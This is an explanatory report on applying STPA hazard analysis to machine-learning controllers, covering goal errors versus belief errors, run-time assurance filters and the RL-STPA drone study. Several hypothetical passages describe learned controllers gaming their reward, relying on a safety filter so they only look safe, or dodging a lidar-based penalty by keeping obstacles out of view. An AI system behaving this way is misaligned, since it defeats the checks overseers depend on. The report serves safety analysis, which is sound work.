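# How STPA studies of machine-learning systems model controllers whose behavior is learned

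## How STPA describes a controller, and where a goal fits

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could cause harm, ideally while they can still change the design. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it from her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). STAMP treats safety as a problem of control, whereas older techniques such as fault tree analysis start from component failures and trace how they combine. In this view, an accident happens when no person or component in the system keeps its behavior within safe limits, which can occur even when nothing has broken.

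The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a standard example of an accident in which every component did what its designers had specified. *STPA Introduction*, a tutorial by Leveson's co-author John Thomas (2024), describes the sequence. When the lander deployed its legs, the footpad sensors picked up the vibration and sent a momentary signal to the computer. The computer registered a touchdown and shut down the descent engine, and the craft fell to the surface at about 50 miles per hour.

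STPA was developed around systems of this sort, in which someone had specified the controller's logic and could read it. Analysts now also apply it to components that learn their behavior from data or reward, in vehicles, drones, clinical tools and large language models. Training makes it more important to consider that a controller may register its situation correctly and still act unsafely because of what it has learned to pursue. Whether an STPA identifies such a case depends a good deal on how the analysts represent the component.

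### The four steps

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the method, using an airliner's wheel brakes as its main example. Analysts begin by listing losses, which can involve anything that stakeholders value and are unwilling to lose, such as lives, the aircraft, a mission or sensitive information. They then derive hazards from these losses. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss if it coincides with "a particular set of worst-case environmental conditions". In the brake example, one hazard is that the aircraft decelerates too little after landing.

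Because that definition includes worst-case conditions, a chemical plant's release of toxic material is a hazard even if the wind carries it away from the nearest town and nobody is harmed. On another day, the wind could blow toward the town. Analysts therefore may not remove a hazard from the list because the bad circumstances look unlikely. Likewise, in the later steps, they may not leave out an unsafe action because a backup system might catch it.

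A hazard must also describe the state of the whole system, without mentioning the part that caused it. Leveson and Thomas give "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" as typical beginners' mistakes, since both are causes of hazards. Their reason is that analysts who write a cause into the hazard tend to overlook less obvious causes of the same state.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a computer program; *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) adds agents built on large language models. In the braking example, the flight crew is at the top, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit is below it, and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. Commands, which STPA calls control actions, run downward, and feedback, such as wheel speed and the weight on the wheels,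 runs upward. The computer controls the brakes but is also a controlled process for the crew, who arm it, set it and can switch it off. An arrow in the diagram means only that a channel for commands or feedback exists, and Leveson and Thomas warn against assuming that commands sent through it are obeyed.

The third step is a search for unsafe control actions (UCAs), meaning actions, or omissions, that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

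- The controller does not provide an action that safety requires, as when the crew has armed the automatic brake and it does not brake during the landing roll.
- The controller provides an action that is unsafe in that context, as when the automatic brake engages during a normal takeoff.
- The controller provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or out of order, as when braking starts well after touchdown.
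- The controller stops a continuous action too soon or keeps it up too long, as when the brakes release before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed.

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete, with subcategories for braking that is too weak, too strong or uneven. They also require the context in a UCA to state the true conditions ("during a normal takeoff"), not the controller's belief about them ("when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing"), because the belief is a cause of the unsafe action and belongs in the next step.

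That last step is to write loss scenarios. Some scenarios explain why a controller would issue an unsafe control action. Others explain why a good command could have no effect, for instance because of a wiring fault or low hydraulic pressure. Leveson and Thomas ask for whole scenarios because a list of factors such as "sensor failure" doesn't show how the factors combine.

### Inside the controller

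To explain an unsafe control action, analysts have to look inside the controller, where the standard diagram shows a control algorithm and process models. In the Handbook's words, the control algorithm "represents the controller's decision-making process", and process models "represent the controller's internal beliefs used to make decisions". The process model takes in feedback and holds an estimate of current conditions, which the control algorithm uses to select an action. For a human controller, the process model is called a mental model, and the control algorithm is called decision-making rules or operating procedures. Writing on AI risk has kept this scheme nearly unchanged. For example, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes the control algorithm as the controller's decision-making logic.

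"Belief" is a technical term here. Saying that the braking computer believes the aircraft is airborne means only that its software holds the value that stands for "airborne". A belief doesn't need its own labelled variable. In a footnote, Leveson and Thomas count the tuning constants of a PID controller as beliefs about how the controlled process responds. This matters for neural networks, where engineers will rarely find a labelled variable for a belief either.

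The diagram doesn't include a goal, although the theory behind it requires one. Leveson and Thomas write that controllers always provide control actions to achieve a goal, and they tie the control hierarchy to a hierarchy of goals. In that hierarchy, the braking computer only has to brake on landing, the crew wants a safe and smooth landing, and air traffic control wants separation and throughput across many flights. Even a thermostat, in their account, has the goal of keeping the room within a temperature range. Thomas takes four conditions for control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby: a controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to determine the system's state, and have a model of the system. He adds that accidents occur because one of these conditions did not hold, so an unsuitable goal can cause an accident just as a faulty sensor can.

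In ordinary engineering, the lack of a separate place for a goal in the controller model causes little trouble. Someone chose the thermostat's setpoint and wrote it down, so a reviewer can find a wrong setpoint in the requirements. The Handbook accordingly has analysts document each controller's responsibilities next to the diagram. But its listed reasons for an unsafe control action are physical failure, an inadequate control algorithm, an unsafe input from another controller and an inadequate process model. An analyst has to record an unsuitable goal under one of these.

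### Thomas's four classes of scenario

A later version of the fourth step makes goals more visible. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, replaces the open-ended search for causes with four classes of scenario, one for each part of the control loop. For every unsafe control action, the analyst writes down all four scenarios and then looks for what could cause each one, with and without component failures. The table gives the form of each scenario when the unsafe action is a command the controller should not have issued, along with Thomas's application to the Mars lander.

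| Class | General form | On the Mars lander |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe controller behavior | Feedback correctly shows the context, and the controller issues the unsafe command anyway | The touchdown input shows that the craft is in the air, and the controller disables the thrusters |
| 2. Unsafe feedback path | The context is real, but feedback does not adequately show it | The craft is in the air, and the touchdown input does not show this |
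| 3. Unsafe control path | The controller does not issue the command, but the process receives it | The controller sends no disable command, and the lander receives one |
| 4. Unsafe process behavior | The process receives no such command, but behaves as if it had | The thrusters receive no disable command and stop all the same |

Unsafe feedback (Class 2) destroyed the real lander, but the class relevant to goals is unsafe controller behavior (Class 1). For this class, Thomas has the analyst assume that the controller received correct input and still produced an unsafe output, then ask why it would make that decision. Since this assumption rules out the sensors, the cause must lie inside the controller or in some other input to it.

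Thomas's list of common answers begins with the controller's responsibilities, which he describes as "desired end states". The list also includes the control algorithm, the process model, the rules by which the controller interprets its inputs, its internal modes, and conflicting inputs from elsewhere. He says responsibilities can be fixed in the design, arrive in real time as a command from another controller, or be adaptive, meaning the controller develops and changes them itself. Thomas designed the scheme for engineered systems in general, but the adaptive case is close to what people worry about in learned systems.

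Thomas reports that engineers have tried the approach for eight years, on projects in nuclear power, spaceflight, aviation, cars and software, and that in every case they found scenarios that earlier work had overlooked. Thomas developed the method himself, so his account deserves some caution. The approach has a logical advantage even without that evidence, because an analyst who must write a Class 1 scenario for each unsafe control action cannot give "the sensor was wrong" as the only explanation.

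### When training produces the control algorithm

A learned controller gets its control algorithm from training. In supervised learning, a program adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model's outputs match a set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the program adjusts them until the model's actions score highly on a reward function, a formula the designers supply. In either case, nobody writes the control algorithm or can read it from the parameters the way a programmer reads code.

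This creates a problem for the Handbook's account of how control algorithms go wrong. Leveson and Thomas distinguish a faulty implementation of the specified algorithm, a flaw in the specified algorithm itself, and a specified algorithm that becomes inadequate as conditions change. All three require a specified algorithm, but the designers of a learned controller specify the data, the score and the training procedure instead. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, makes the more general point that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components, while analysts have to reinterpret them for trained neural control policies.

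The score is also only a proxy for what the designers want. Suppose an aircraft maker trained an automatic brake by reinforcement learning. The designers want safe, comfortable landings, but the score can include only what they can measure, such as stopping distance, jolts to the cabin and brake wear. Training then favors any behavior that raises the score, including behavior the designers would have ruled out if they had thought of it.

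Training also covers a limited range of conditions. On a runway or in weather unlike anything in training, the controller still produces an output, but its good record in other conditions is weak evidence of what that output will be. Written software can also meet unforeseen conditions, as the Mars lander's did. But once somebody has thought of a new case, engineers can trace through written code to work out what it will do, whereas with a trained network they mostly have to run it to find out.

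### Belief error and goal error

Braking too weakly during the landing roll is an unsafe control action, and the invented brake could do it for two different reasons. In one scenario, the runway is wet and the wheels slide without turning much, so the wheel-speed sensors read low. The controller estimates that the aircraft has almost stopped and eases off. This is a belief error because a false process model explains the unsafe action, and the choice was reasonable given that model.

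In the other scenario, the process model has the right speed and remaining runway length, but the controller still eases off. It does so because the reward function penalized jolts to the cabin, and a gentle stop had no drawback on the long, dry runways used in training. This is a goal error because what the controller pursues explains the unsafe action. Saying that the controller pursues something means only that its choices consistently favor some outcomes over others, which is no more than the Handbook claims for the thermostat.

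Both scenarios involve the same unsafe control action and hazard, so the first three steps of STPA don't distinguish them. But they need different remedies. A better speed sensor would fix the belief error but not the goal error. To address the goal error, the designers would have to change the reward and retrain the controller, or give another controller the authority to override the brake. If analysts consider only the belief error, they will recommend the sensor, and the people who install it will think the hazard has been resolved.

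A goal error can also occur without any malfunction. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) observes that environmental conditions and the state of the system can lead to an unsafe control action even when every component in the control loop operates properly. The gentle brake fits this description because it does what its training rewarded.

The two errors are harder to tell apart in practice than to define. Either a wrong estimate or unsound priorities alone could explain weak braking. In written software, an engineer can inspect the variable that holds the estimate. With a trained network, investigators can feed in clear, correct inputs and see whether the unsafe action persists, which is more or less an experimental version of Thomas's Class 1. If the action persists, the estimate may still be wrong, because a controller can misinterpret or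 ignore correct feedback. Class 1 is therefore wider than goal error, and an analyst who reaches it still has to determine whether the process model was correct.

Some scenarios are neither belief errors nor goal errors. In one from the Handbook, processing delays inside the computer make the brake command arrive too late. In another, the crew sees a fault indication but does not switch the computer off, because the operating procedures did not include that step. The crew's beliefs are correct in the second scenario, the computer's may well be correct in the first, and neither scenario involves a wrong goal. Both are defects in the control algorithm, and calling them goal errors would make the term meaningless.

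### The places where a goal can appear

"The brake values comfort over stopping distance" cannot be a hazard in STPA, because it refers to a component and gives a cause. It also cannot be the context of an unsafe control action, for the same reason that a belief cannot. A goal can therefore enter the analysis only in the last step, as part of a loss scenario. From here on, a "goal-related hazard" means a hazard with at least one loss scenario that contains a goal error.

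By then the analyst has already drawn the control structure and looks for causes by working through its parts. If no part of the diagram could hold a goal, nothing in it prompts the analyst to ask about one. Leveson and Thomas write that confusion over who controls whom usually has little effect on the results. For example, an analyst who labels a control action as feedback will still find the scenario in which it arrives late, but will list it under feedback problems. The mislabeled arrow is still in the diagram and gets examined under either label, so this reassurance does not extend to something the analyst never drew. A thoughtful analyst could still answer Thomas's question about why the controller would make this decision by naming a goal, whatever the diagram shows, but the method then relies on the analyst's imagination, which it was meant to support.

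An analyst can put a goal in four places, and published studies of learned components differ in which they choose. The most direct is the learned controller's control algorithm. The goal is then whatever the trained rule favors, and it appears in the analysis as a cause of unsafe controller behavior. This requires the analyst to look inside the controller, or at least to reason about what training rewarded.

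A goal can also come from a higher controller's instructions. For example, the crew sets the braking mode, and an operator gives a language model its task. If the analyst draws the training process as a controller, the reward function is part of its instructions. Leveson and Thomas treat an unsafe input from another controller as an unsafe control action of that other controller, so the analyst then asks why somebody chose this instruction or reward. The analyst can then overlook the case in which the instruction was sound but the learned component came to pursue something else.

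A learned component can also be modeled as the controlled process, with the people who oversee it as its controller. Its goals are then part of the state that the overseers have to estimate. If the component pursues a different goal from the one they think it has, the analysis records the error as a flaw in the overseers' process model, even though the component's goal is itself wrong. This can be useful because it directs attention to the feedback the overseers would need, but it is less likely to prompt analysts to ask how the component acquired the goal.

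Finally, the analyst can leave the goal outside the system boundary, in the environment. The Handbook treats adversaries in much this way. To cover security, the analyst takes the existing scenarios and asks how an adversary could cause the same faults, for example by spoofing a wheel-speed signal, and takes the adversary's intent as given. This choice is cautious when combined with the worst-case clause, because the analyst must assume that the intent is bad whenever bad intent would matter. But Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around the things over which designers have some control, so leaving the goal outside treats it as something designers can't control. They can build the system to withstand a bad goal, but no loss scenario will lead them back to the training that produced it.

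## The learned component as one opaque controller

The simplest way to include a learned component in a control structure is to draw it as a single box that takes in observations and outputs actions. The analyst places the box in the hierarchy, with controllers above it and a process below, but leaves its process model and control algorithm blank.

Analysts have good reason to leave them blank, because anything they wrote there for a trained network would be partly a guess, and later readers could mistake the guess for a finding. An opaque box limits the analysis to what people can observe. But an analyst who leaves the control algorithm blank needs some other way to find out why the controller acted unsafely.

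### How common the choice is

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed how analysts had applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components. They narrowed 144 papers to 59 and then to 31. All 31 model each component as a whole, so any neural network is a single box with no internal parts. Only two of the 31 model how engineers develop the component as well as how it operates. The other 29 leave the training data, the reward and the training procedure out of the diagram.

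Given those two findings, an analyst would come across a goal in few places. Qi and colleagues list incomplete reward design among the hazards that an STPA that covers only operation will miss. Their proposed extension, DeepSTPA, adds the development process to the diagram.

The figures describe the field in 2023, and they don't quite measure opacity. An analyst can draw a network as one box and still describe the controller's model of its surroundings. The survey therefore shows that none of these analysts had modeled the parts of a network, but some may have described the controller in more detail than a single box shows.

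*A Review on Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis in Automated Driving* (Zhang, Lü and colleagues, 2024) is a later review that sorts studies by purpose but does not update the count. Its four categories are protection against faults, hazards that arise without any fault, cybersecurity, and interaction with drivers. It treats automated driving as another software-intensive system and repeats STPA's principle that software does not fail, so hazards come from flawed requirements or implementation, or from unsafe interaction with the rest of the system. That principle works well for software written by hand. For a trained driving policy, the closest thing to a requirement is the training objective, and the review's categories don't separate studies that examine this objective from those that don't.

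Two of the reviewers, Zhang Yuxin and Lü Zhouhang, soon took up this problem with other researchers at Jilin University. They studied end-to-end driving systems, in which engineers train everything from sensor input to vehicle control together. In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) write that conventional STPA treats such a system as a single "black-box" controller. They say that analysts therefore can't examine how the model's internal modules interact, consider only the system's operation, and have difficulty identifying hazards that come from biased data, fragile models or "inappropriate optimization objectives". The last of these is close to what this report calls a goal error.

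Kou and colleagues have an interest in stressing the older diagram's weaknesses because they are arguing for their own alternative. Their alternative also suits the driving systems they study, which are made of named modules, such as perception and planning, that an analyst can model separately. A single network that turns sensor readings directly into actions has no such modules.

The 2023 survey also predates most work on frontier AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes the use of STPA in that field as recent and cites AI studies from 2024 onward. In one of these, *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon counted only a handful of earlier applications to AI systems and algorithmic harms. They tried STPA on a linear regression, a reinforcement-learning system and text-to-image models, and concluded that its concepts carry over but that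 analysts have to adapt them to, among other things, the opacity of the model. They stress that opacity varies. An analyst can read the weights of a linear regression, and so can choose whether to draw it as an opaque box, but has much less choice with a large neural network.

### Containing the controller without explaining it

Analysts who can't say why a controller would act unsafely can still try to keep its unsafe actions from taking effect. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) uses STPA to set requirements for a system designed to do this, in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. A second program, the run time assurance system, checks each command before it reaches the controls, and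 a human safety pilot on board can take over at any time.

The network outputs a desired command, u_des. The assurance program then sends the aircraft whichever command u is closest to it among those that satisfy every safety constraint:

minimize ‖u_des − u‖² subject to BC_i(x, u) ≥ 0 for every constraint i

Each constraint starts from a safety margin h_i(x), where x is the state of the aircraft. The margin is zero at the limit and positive on the safe side of it. The constraint function is BC_i = dh_i/dt + α(h_i), where dh_i/dt is how fast the margin would change under command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate allowed falls to zero as the margin does. In an invented example where the margin is spare distance and α(h) is 0.5h per second, the wingman could close at up to 50 meters per second with 100 meters to spare, at up to 5 with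 10 meters to spare, and not at all at the limit. Designers also have to account for speed when defining the margins, because an aircraft can be at a permitted distance but already closing too fast to stop.

The calculation does not depend on why the network output u_des. The program would correct the output whether the network had misestimated the distance or had learned to prioritize a quick rejoin over separation. For the hazards the program covers, an analyst loses little by treating the network as opaque.

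The safety wrapper covers collision with the lead aircraft and departure from the permitted airspace, because engineers can write both as inequalities. *RL-STPA* makes the general objection that such wrappers "struggle with emergent behaviors not anticipated during design".

A filter could also conceal a goal error. Hobbs and colleagues deliberately separate the two jobs, so that the network is responsible for performance and the assurance program for safety. The network's training includes safety constraints only in a "soft" form, as desirable but not required. They add that engineers can also run the filter during training so that the network explores safely. If the reward then carried no penalty for the filter's interventions, a network could learn to fly straight toward the limit and rely on the filter to stop it, and its flights would look safe until the filter failed.

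### Subtasks in place of a control structure

Steven Senczyszyn of Michigan Technological University and his colleagues wanted to find failures nobody had anticipated. Their Army-funded method, *RL-STPA*, applies to reinforcement learning policies, the learned rules that turn observations into actions. They call the policy a black box and don't try to model its interior. In an earlier presentation of the project, *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)*, Senczyszyn (2025) headed one slide with the claim that STPA is "not Sufficient for RL" and asked on the next how to model a control structure in reinforcement learning at all.

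Part of the difficulty is computational. The controller has no internal structure that an analyst could use to divide the work, so applying STPA directly would mean considering every combination of situation and action, and for a drone both vary continuously. The team therefore divides the mission instead.

The first step, listing losses and hazards, is the same as in ordinary STPA. In the second, analysts break the mission into subtasks instead of drawing the control structure. They can divide it by mission phase, by grouping situations in which the network shows similar activation patterns, or by asking experts how the task naturally divides. Engineers test the policy one subtask at a time, but they still train it on the whole mission with a single reward so that it learns to balance competing objectives.

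Treating the learned component as one opaque controller changes what counts as a control action. A policy may issue a continuous stream of small adjustments, none of which is recognizable as a decision to avoid a tree. The analysts therefore treat the subtask ("obstacle avoidance") as the action and apply STPA's four types of unsafe control action to it. They remark that "unsafe agent actions" might be a better name.

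The fourth step replaces reasoning about a diagram with experiments. The analysts run the trained policy on each subtask, record its paths, and then repeat the runs under various disturbances. The table gives the team's proposed ranges. The last column, which is not theirs, relates each group to the classes of loss scenario that Thomas defined.

| Disturbance | Proposed range | Closest class in Thomas's scheme |
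|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.5; 0 to 50% of the field of view blocked; delay of 0 to 5 frames | Unsafe feedback path (Class 2) |
| Actuators | Response lag of 0 to 5 time steps; random noise with a standard deviation of 0 to 0.5 | Unsafe control path (Class 3) |
| Environment | Wind of 0 to 40 mph; fog density of 0 to 1; moving obstacles | Mostly unsafe process behavior (Class 4), although fog affects feedback |

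None of the groups corresponds to Class 1, in which the controller receives correct input but still acts unsafely. The closest test is the undisturbed baseline run, which mattered in the drone study.

The analysts then turn the results into two kinds of requirement. Operational bounds specify the conditions in which the policy has performed safely. Training modifications change the reward or the training conditions. After making these modifications, the analysts return to the subtasks and test again.

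### The delivery drone

The team's example is a simulated quadrotor that delivers packages in a forest. They modeled it on the Crazyflie 2.0, with lidar (a laser rangefinder), GPS and motion sensors. Under its operating requirements, it must fly no faster than 15 meters per second, stay at least 0.25 meters from obstacles, and deliver the payload within 0.5 meters of the target.

They list four losses: death or injury of a person, property damage, damage to or destruction of the drone, and failure of the mission. There are three hazards:

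- H-1: the drone violates its minimum separation from obstacles, including other aircraft.
- H-2: the drone fails to reach its destination.
- H-3: the drone fails to recover from an excessive maneuver.

Two constraints address H-1. The drone must keep the 0.25-meter distance, and if it does not, something must detect the violation and prevent a collision.

The team identified the subtasks by dividing successful missions into three phases: takeoff and point-to-point navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They trained the policy on the whole mission with Proximal Policy Optimization, a common algorithm in which one network chooses actions and a second estimates how much reward will follow. They first tuned the algorithm's settings over 50 trials, then trained the policy for 20 million time steps. They based their reward function on two earlier papers on autonomous drone landing.

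The published results concern obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone starts a fixed distance from an obstacle, with its target on the far side, and has to get the same distance past the obstacle. The team ran the baseline 20 times. They also scored the policy on this subtask alone with a penalty of −5 × (d_thresh − d_lidar) / d_thresh, where d_thresh is the minimum separation and d_lidar is the distance the lidar reads. The penalty is zero at the minimum separation, −2.5 at half of it and −5 at contact.

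They wrote one unsafe control action of each type. The drone does not avoid an obstacle it is approaching, makes an avoidance maneuver when there is no obstacle, starts avoiding an obstacle too late, or avoids it too weakly to keep a safe distance. The unnecessary maneuver leads to H-3, and the other three actions lead to H-1.

Success fell steadily as the wind rose:

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
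| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9.0 m/s | 55% |
| 18.0 m/s | 40% |

In still air, the team also replaced the single tree with a cluster of three. Success dropped to 90%, and the drone came too close to the trees several times. They attribute these failures to avoidance that was too weak. In the 9-meter wind, they saw some corrections that were too strong and others that were too weak.

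The samples are small, so even a perfect record in 20 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. The strongest wind, 18 meters per second, is also faster than the drone may fly, so some failures in it may have been unavoidable with any controller. Still, a policy that looked flawless in training conditions failed almost half the time in a moderate wind, and that pattern is clear enough for an operator to act on by keeping the drone on the ground.

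In the easiest condition, with one tree and no wind, the drone got past the tree every time, but it violated the minimum separation. The team say this "does not lead to a loss scenario" and conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to its initial training, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind up to 4.5 meters per second.

That conclusion does not follow in STPA's terms. Coming too close to an obstacle is H-1, the first hazard on the team's list, and it counts as a hazard even when no loss follows. The team seems to have judged safety by the success rate, which is easy to tabulate, instead of by whether the hazard occurred.

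### Where the policy fails, and why

Tests of this kind show where and when a policy fails, without requiring a theory of how the network works. They can also expose failures that no analyst would have predicted from a diagram. This may be enough for setting operating limits.

In STPA, a loss scenario explains an unsafe control action. The drone study reverses this order: the team identify a loss scenario from the recorded paths and attribute it to an unsafe control action, namely that the drone did not avoid the tree strongly enough. This describes what the drone did, but not why the policy avoided the tree too weakly. On that question, the study reports only that failures became more frequent with wind and with more trees. The team write that they can identify statistical correlations between conditions and failures, while true causal understanding of the network's decisions "remains limited".

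For failures in wind, a correlation is often a good enough guide, because the obvious reading is that the policy had too little practice in wind. It's a poor guide to the close pass in still air, where there was no disturbance to correlate with anything. At least three explanations fit:

- The reward gave little or no weight to distance as long as the drone did not hit the tree, and a close pass is a shorter route. This would be a goal error.
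- The lidar reading was right, but the network misjudged the gap. This would be a belief error.
- The network judged the gap correctly, and its reward did favor a wider path, but it had not yet learned to turn sharply enough. This would be a plain lack of skill.

The recorded paths would look much the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More training with an unchanged reward could fix the third and would tend to entrench the first. An analyst who models the controller as an opaque box has no reason to list the three separately, because they differ only in what happens inside it.

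### Whether retraining catches a wrong reward

The team have an answer to this criticism in the *RL-STPA* loop, where analysts feed the hazards they find back into training, and one standard way to do this is to adjust the reward. The team say that this repeated testing and improvement can identify loss scenarios that arise from "insufficient reward functions". On that view, analysts can correct a bad reward without explaining the policy's behavior.

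The drone study partly supports this. For the wind failures, the team added training stages at each wind level, each lasting 3 million time steps. For the close passes, they changed the reward to penalize the policy for breaching the minimum separation. They did therefore work back from a listed hazard to the reward. But the publication omits the retraining results for lack of space, so it gives no evidence that the change worked. Because the team made both changes in the same revision, even a new policy that kept its distance would not by itself show whether the old reward had been at fault or the policy had just needed more training.

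An analyst could check the reward more directly, without opening the network. The simulator and the original reward function are both available, so the analyst could compute the score for the close pass and for a wider one. If the close pass scored higher, training had favored it, and the fault lay in the reward. If the wider pass scored higher, the policy had failed to learn the behavior its reward favored. Modeling the component as one opaque controller allows this comparison but doesn't prompt it, because the analyst's model of the system leaves out the reward.

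The loop caught the close passes because the hazard list included a figure of 0.25 meters, which the team had taken from the operating requirements and not from the reward. That independence is easy to lose. The team point out that analysts can evaluate a policy on "different portions of the reward function" after training, which they say makes testing by subtask possible. But an evaluation built only from parts of the reward will miss whatever the reward omits. If the designers had never thought of separation, neither the training score nor the test score would have included it, and the drone would have passed the test.

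The corrected reward can also be wrong. If the new penalty uses the same formula as the test, it depends on the distance the lidar reads, which is not always the true distance. The drone could then avoid the penalty by keeping a branch out of its field of view instead of staying away from the branch. Another round of testing would catch this only if someone measured the true distance separately.

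Retraining is least likely to help when the reward is right but the policy has learned to pursue something that merely coincided with it. In the obstacle test, the target is always on the far side of the tree. If that were also true in training, a policy that had learned to fly to the target would earn the same reward and take the same paths as one that had learned to fly to the far side of the nearest tree. More wind or noisier sensors would make both fail more often, for much the same reasons. To tell them apart, an analyst would have to move the target to the near side of the tree, and a list of winds, delays and sensor faults would not lead them to try that.

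## Giving the learned controller an explicit process model

The drone that flew too close to a tree in still air may have estimated the gap wrongly, or it may have estimated the gap correctly and flown through anyway. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst needs an explicit process model, which lists the information the controller needs. For a self-driving car, the list would include the car's speed, its position in the lane, the objects around it and where they are heading. For each item, the analyst asks how the controller's estimate of it could become wrong and which unsafe control actions would follow.

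An explicit process model specifies only half of the controller. The control algorithm, where a learned goal would sit, can remain as unspecified as it was when the controller was modeled as an opaque box. An analyst can find belief errors directly from the list of what the process model contains, but will find goal errors only by also asking what the controller would do if everything on the list were right.

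### Deriving the variables from the hazards

Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, gives a procedure for choosing the variables, so that the list doesn't depend on what an analyst happens to think of. He writes every unsafe control action as a combination of four elements, (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller, which can issue the command.
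- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- Co is the context, a set of conditions that each pair one variable with one value.

In Thomas's running example, a train's door controller (SC) provides (T) the open-door command (CA) while the train is moving (Co). The context pairs the variable "train motion" with the value "moving". Thomas handles commands that come too early or too late by adding columns to his tables or by stating the timing as a condition. For instance, he rewrites "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early" as the arm capturing the vehicle while the vehicle's thrusters are on, so engineers know what to prevent.

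The variables come from the hazards. One of Thomas's examples is a procedure for one aircraft to pass another, where the hazard is that they come too close together. To prevent this, a controller needs to know the current, required and future separation. Thomas breaks future separation down into each aircraft's position, trajectory and flight plan. A self-driving car's list includes predicted paths for the same reason.

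His rule is that a controller's process model must contain at least the variables and values that appear in its hazardous contexts. Engineers can use the rule to check whether the controller in an existing design receives enough information, or to decide what feedback to provide in a new one.

### A braking command, worked through

In an invented example, a trained network drives a car, and one hazard is that the car comes too close to another road user. Three variables matter for the command "brake hard". The car is either stopped or moving. The area ahead contains no object, an object that will stay out of the car's path, or an object that will cross it. The nearest vehicle behind is either far back or close. These values give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 contexts and, with two types of unsafe control action per context, 24 candidates. Engineers then strike out the candidates that cannot cause a hazard.

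Thomas defines two functions for this step. HP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if providing the command in that context causes hazard H, and HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) is true if not providing it does. A third function, R(SC, CA, Co), is true when the controller is required to give the command. Safe behavior has to satisfy two conditions for every hazard and context:

HP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬R(SC, CA, Co)

HNP(H, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ R(SC, CA, Co)

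In words, the controller must not give a command that causes a hazard, and must give one whose absence does. For the moving car, the results are as follows, with "no object" and "object staying clear" combined because they come out the same:

| Object ahead | Vehicle behind | Is braking hard hazardous? | Is not braking hard hazardous? | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or staying clear | Far | No | No | Either is allowed |
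| None, or staying clear | Close | Yes | No | Do not brake hard |
| Crossing | Far | No | Yes | Brake hard |
| Crossing | Close | Yes | Yes | No safe choice |

The third row gives the unsafe control action (driving network, not provided, brake hard, {car moving, object crossing, vehicle behind far}). Thomas shows that a program can generate the relevant false beliefs from such tables. Here, the false belief could be that the car is stopped, that nothing is ahead, or that the object will stay clear. The correct belief could also come too late.

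The hazard depends on the direction of the error. If a train door controller's process model wrongly places the train at a platform, the controller may open the doors onto the track, while the opposite error may cause no hazard. Thomas therefore suggests designing the controller to assume that the train is not at a platform whenever the sensor sends nothing or its messages are corrupt. The car has no equally safe default, because if it treats every doubtful object as about to cross, it will sometimes brake hard unnecessarily with another vehicle close behind.

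A controller's process model can also be wrong for reasons other than a bad sensor. Leveson and Thomas give the example of TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which starts up with values that assume the aircraft is on the ground. Those values may be wrong if pilots restart it in the air. Leveson and Thomas also warn that a controller may issue a command and update its process model as if the command had taken effect. A network trained in a simulator where the brakes always worked could learn a similar assumption, even though nobody programmed it.

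### When every belief is correct

The flaws that Thomas's procedure derives from the tables are all false or late beliefs. He calls a flawed process model "an important causal factor", not the only one, and leaves analysts to find other causes. This gap is fairly small for the controllers he had in mind, because the same tables produce the requirement R, and engineers can build the controller to meet R or check an existing specification against it. If R is sound and the software implements it promptly and correctly, an unsafe command suggests that the controller had a false belief.

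Designers don't build R into a learned controller, and training doesn't guarantee that the controller will satisfy it. An analyst who stops at the derived list of beliefs assumes that the network would choose the right actions if it had the right information.

The last row of the table shows why this assumption matters. Braking and not braking are both hazardous there, so no R can satisfy both conditions. Accurate information about the road isn't enough to determine what the car should do, because the answer also depends on which collision is worse. Suppose the reward function subtracts 10 points for any collision. Braking hard carries a 60% chance that the vehicle behind hits the car, and not braking carries a 50% chance that the car hits a pedestrian. The expected penalties are 6 and 5 points, so training favors not braking. Even with accurate estimates of both risks, the network could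 drive into the pedestrian because the reward function penalizes both collisions equally. If the penalty for the rear collision stayed at 10 points, the designers would have to set the penalty for hitting a pedestrian above 12 points for training to favor braking.

Thomas's consistency check flags such rows automatically, and his study of a nuclear plant suggests that engineers can easily miss them. One valve in the plant can isolate a steam generator from the rest of the cooling loop. Closing it contains a leak but removes a means of cooling the reactor. Thomas's four variables, with two values each, gave 16 contexts. Seven of them combined a rupture or leak with inadequate backup cooling, so both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, he reported that earlier safety analyses may not have examined these contexts for that valve.

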